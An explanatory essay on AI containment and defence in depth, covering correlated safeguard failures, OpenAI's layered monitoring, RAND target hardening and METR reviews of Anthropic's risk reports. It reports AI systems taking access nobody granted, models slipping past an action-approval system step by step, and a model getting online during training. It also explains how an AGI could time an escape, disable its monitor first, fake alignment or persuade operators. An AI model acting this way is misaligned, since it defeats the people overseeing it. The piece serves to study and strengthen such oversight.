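A mediocre safeguard that fails for different reasons than the others is worth more here than a good one that fails when they do. Dung and Mai similarly think research should often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that merely fail less often. In their example, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but if they always failed together, using all ten would be no better than using one.

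### Which safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of aligning an AI against seven general reasons such methods might fail. The cheapest methods were training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. These three shared almost all of their weaknesses. For example, an AI that learned early in training to fake good behaviour could defeat all three.

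Other methods complemented each other better. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, which could expose an AI that was faking, but the two might collude. Representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, avoids the collusion problem but might be vulnerable to early deception. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is based on judgement, not experiments.

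They left out monitoring and resource limits, but several of the reasons they give for failure apply to those too. A sudden jump in ability could help an AGI find a flaw in its sandbox, fool its monitor and persuade its operator, all in the same week. A company in financial trouble might loosen the spending cap, cut the monitoring budget and skip some alignment tests. An AGI that fakes good behaviour gives people a reason to think they no longer need an air gap, though it doesn't weaken the air gap directly.

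An AGI that is good at hacking could get past sandboxes, software spending caps and narrow permissions. If an air gap, an off switch and a rule that the operator must approve every action all depend on the same operator, an AGI could defeat all three by persuading that person. The company would do better to combine the two kinds of safeguard and put different people in charge of them. For example, it could keep the monitor's records on a machine that the AGI can't write to, and give the key to the network cabinet to somebody who never talks to the AGI.

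Resource limits and alignment fail for fairly different reasons, since a badly configured network has little to do with a flaw in training, so one may still work when the other fails. But an aligned AGI has no particular reason to attack its sandbox, so the sandbox matters most when alignment has already failed. Two years without an incident are therefore weak evidence of how well it would hold. The company running the AGI needs to know how often the sandbox stops an AI that is trying to get out.

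### An adversary that can wait

Defence in depth works best against accidents that happen at random. Suppose the sandbox has a usable flaw, the monitor is down, and the operator is distracted, each for one hour in ten and independently of the others. An accident at a random time would then coincide with all three failures once in a thousand times.

But a thousand hours is only about six weeks, so all three safeguards will be down in the same hour about nine times a year. An AGI that can recognise such an hour needs only one. Against such an AGI, the safeguards provide a delay of a few weeks, even though their failures are completely independent. The company can improve its odds by hiding the state of its safeguards, so that the AGI has to guess and risks getting caught. It can also keep sessions short, so that the AGI has fewer hours to choose from.

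A capable adversary can also make one failure cause another. If it breaks into the machine that runs the monitor, it can switch the monitor off before doing anything else. It can learn from experience, too. OpenAI described a long-running model that learned the blind spots of the system that approved its actions, then got past that system with a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused the model's internal use and rebuilt the safeguards to judge whole sequences of actions as well as single ones. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more.

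### How OpenAI combines its safeguards

OpenAI now relies on defence in depth more explicitly than it once relied on isolation. Its general statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, states, "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." In November 2026 the company explained in detail how it does this. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four safeguards: alignment, isolation, monitoring, and blocking, in which automatic filters stop dangerous requests and actions.

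The mixture changes as the model moves from training to public release, and it has to pass a safety review at each step.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | They train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, blocking and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, blocking and later investigation |

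During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. By the second stage, the model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its staff's messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers this a major change in risk. If the alignment tests missed a problem, isolation will no longer limit the harm.

Monitoring is expensive. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. Simple detectors check every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If these find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

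The September incident, in which a model got online during training, tested this arrangement. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it 3 minutes later, but people took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, or if the system goes down. That removes one delay, but somebody still has to make the decision.

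The parts of this combination may share a weakness, because OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other AI models. A monitor closely related to the model it watches may have the same blind spots, or may collude with it. This is a good reason to keep some crude physical limits, such as removing network cables, that don't depend on a model's judgment.

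### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would give limits a larger role than most of the people quoted so far. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people who fear superintelligence should worry about power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, they argue, so people have become powerful mainly through their technology and institutions. On this view, developers can let AI become more intelligent as long as they stop it from gaining power that people haven't chosen to give it.

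Narayanan and Kapoor point out that engineers already have many ways to limit what a system can do. Security specialists give each program only the access it needs. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Neither method requires the people in charge to be smarter than the system they control.

They also doubt that alignment is enough by itself, because a model often can't determine what its work is for. An AI asked to write a persuasive email may be unable to determine whether it is helping with a sales campaign or a fraud. The recipient's email filter is better placed to distinguish the two.

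Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a company would not put a badly misaligned AI in charge of a factory. An AI that followed its instructions in absurdly literal ways would fail at smaller jobs first, and nobody would give it a bigger one. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly, over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave plenty of time to find such faults.

This is a good argument about careless AIs, but a patient AI would do the small jobs perfectly. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that control without alignment isn't enough, and that people are already adopting AI much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

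The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI agents have been poor at running cafés and shops, and customers have not rushed to let them. But programmers have handed most of their work to agents within a couple of years, and many stopped checking each action because it was tedious. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because nobody had given those agents the access they used. Even a company that is careful about how much power it gives an AI has to worry that the AI will take more.

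In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and several of their opponents agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree about how long such a rule would hold.

### Protecting the targets

A box protects people only from the AI inside it. The think tank RAND has therefore considered protecting the things an AI might attack, such as power stations and weapons. Its paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* hypothesizes that people could make critical systems secure even against a superintelligence. Unlike boxing or alignment, this would work against an AI from any developer, including a careless or hostile one.

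RAND suggests familiar tools, including air gaps, metal enclosures, narrow data links and encryption. Greater intelligence doesn't always help against these. For example, a 256-bit encryption key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to try, however clever. RAND also suggests requiring several people to act together to open an important system. It accepts that an AI might persuade one of them, but thinks requiring enough people could make success very unlikely.

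Critics reply that human attackers have already beaten many of these safeguards. An attacker who can't guess a key may still persuade or trick somebody who knows it. A long chain of people helps much less if the same argument works on all of them. Protecting a whole country would take years, and engineers would have to keep redoing the work as AI improved.

There are also many targets. Suppose a country has 10,000 important sites, each with a 99.9% chance of resisting an attack. The chance that all of them resist is less than 1 in 20,000, and an AI that attacked every site would get into ten on average. This would be survivable if no ten sites could cause a catastrophe, so it makes sense to start by protecting nuclear and biological weapons. That is worthwhile even if the larger hypothesis is wrong, because people might attack them too.

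A second RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what governments could do after an AI had spread around the world. They could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, shut down the global internet, or release other AI systems to hunt for it. RAND found that these options might not work, and that the most drastic would themselves do terrible damage. A cap on outgoing data would do very little harm by comparison.

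### Whether partial containment is better than partial alignment

Supporters of containment on AI safety forums argue, more modestly, that even imperfect containment helps because it gives people more time. Alignment, they say, may have to be nearly perfect, because an AGI with slightly wrong aims could still be catastrophic. They add that a contained AGI that only answers questions would still be very useful. Some would also rotate the people who talk to it, keep its answers dry, and ensure that nobody who talks to it can let it out.

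These precautions are sensible and mostly inexpensive. But the contrast between containment and alignment is oversimplified. Containment can fail all at once, because an AGI that has copied itself to a secret server is no longer mostly contained. Partial alignment may also help, because an AGI that cared somewhat about people's welfare might stop well short of a catastrophe, even if it had other aims nobody intended.

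Supporters also accept that companies have little incentive to contain AI, and want governments to require containment, as they require safety measures at nuclear power plants. Such a law would deal with competition between the companies it covers, but it would not contain a model whose weights are already public.

### What limits cost

The most obvious drawback of a limit is that it makes AI less useful. Dung and Mai call this kind of drawback a safety tax. In their example, the world could avoid catastrophes by building only AI as weak as that of 2010, but hardly anyone would agree to do so. A strict limit that most companies refuse to adopt may therefore reduce risk less than a loose one that they accept.

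Companies will give up more for safety when the danger is obvious. OpenAI's two-week pause in August, soon after its agents broke into Hugging Face, was its first pause in any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Limits can also make people too confident. Suppose an air gap halves the chance that any one job leads to an accident, and the company feels safe enough to give its AGI three times as many jobs. The total risk then rises by half, even though each job is safer.

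Sometimes the intended limit isn't in place. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude in July, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth that its first search had missed. All four happened because of a misconfiguration in tests that were supposed to be offline, which the same outside partner had built.

One remedy is to make developers write down what they are relying on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document the safety of a major training run before they continue it. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this, since AI is much harder to predict than a reactor. Even a rough version would be useful if it made a company state which safeguards must hold and what would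 make several of them fail together.

The last drawback of resource limits is that engineers who spend a year improving a sandbox can't spend that year on alignment, the only one of these safeguards that could make an AGI safe to release. Some limits, such as narrow permissions, take little work and also protect against ordinary hackers, so a company should want them anyway. A fully isolated data centre takes far more work. It is easiest to justify when researchers use it to safely study a model they don't yet trust, because then it helps with alignment too.

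### How long limits will be enough

Resource limits may look more effective than they are because today's AI isn't good enough to defeat them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that judged the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in its own models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training or other safeguards.

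The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and drew only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is less confident in the company's safeguards than in its models. The report calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects all its behaviour. If one did, limits and monitoring would have to work without any help from alignment, and the report considers it only "somewhat likely" that something would prevent a catastrophe. It also warns that capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may have hidden abilities.

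A safeguard that depends on a model's weakness can become outdated quickly. If a company had relied on the May 2025 Claude model's poor performance in Palisade's self-replication tests, it would have needed a new safeguard within the year.

Models may cross other thresholds without anyone being sure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered a different danger, that AI will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic set as an early warning.

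Faster progress would shorten the time that every limit lasts. Suppose a sandbox will hold until models become eight times better at finding flaws. If their ability doubles every six months, the sandbox will last 18 months, and a company that rebuilds it every year will replace it in time. If their ability doubles every three months, the sandbox will last nine months, and the same company will spend part of each year relying on one that no longer works. Tests that used only the model already inside would give the company no warning, so it would have to test the sandbox against a more capable model and rebuild it when that model got out.
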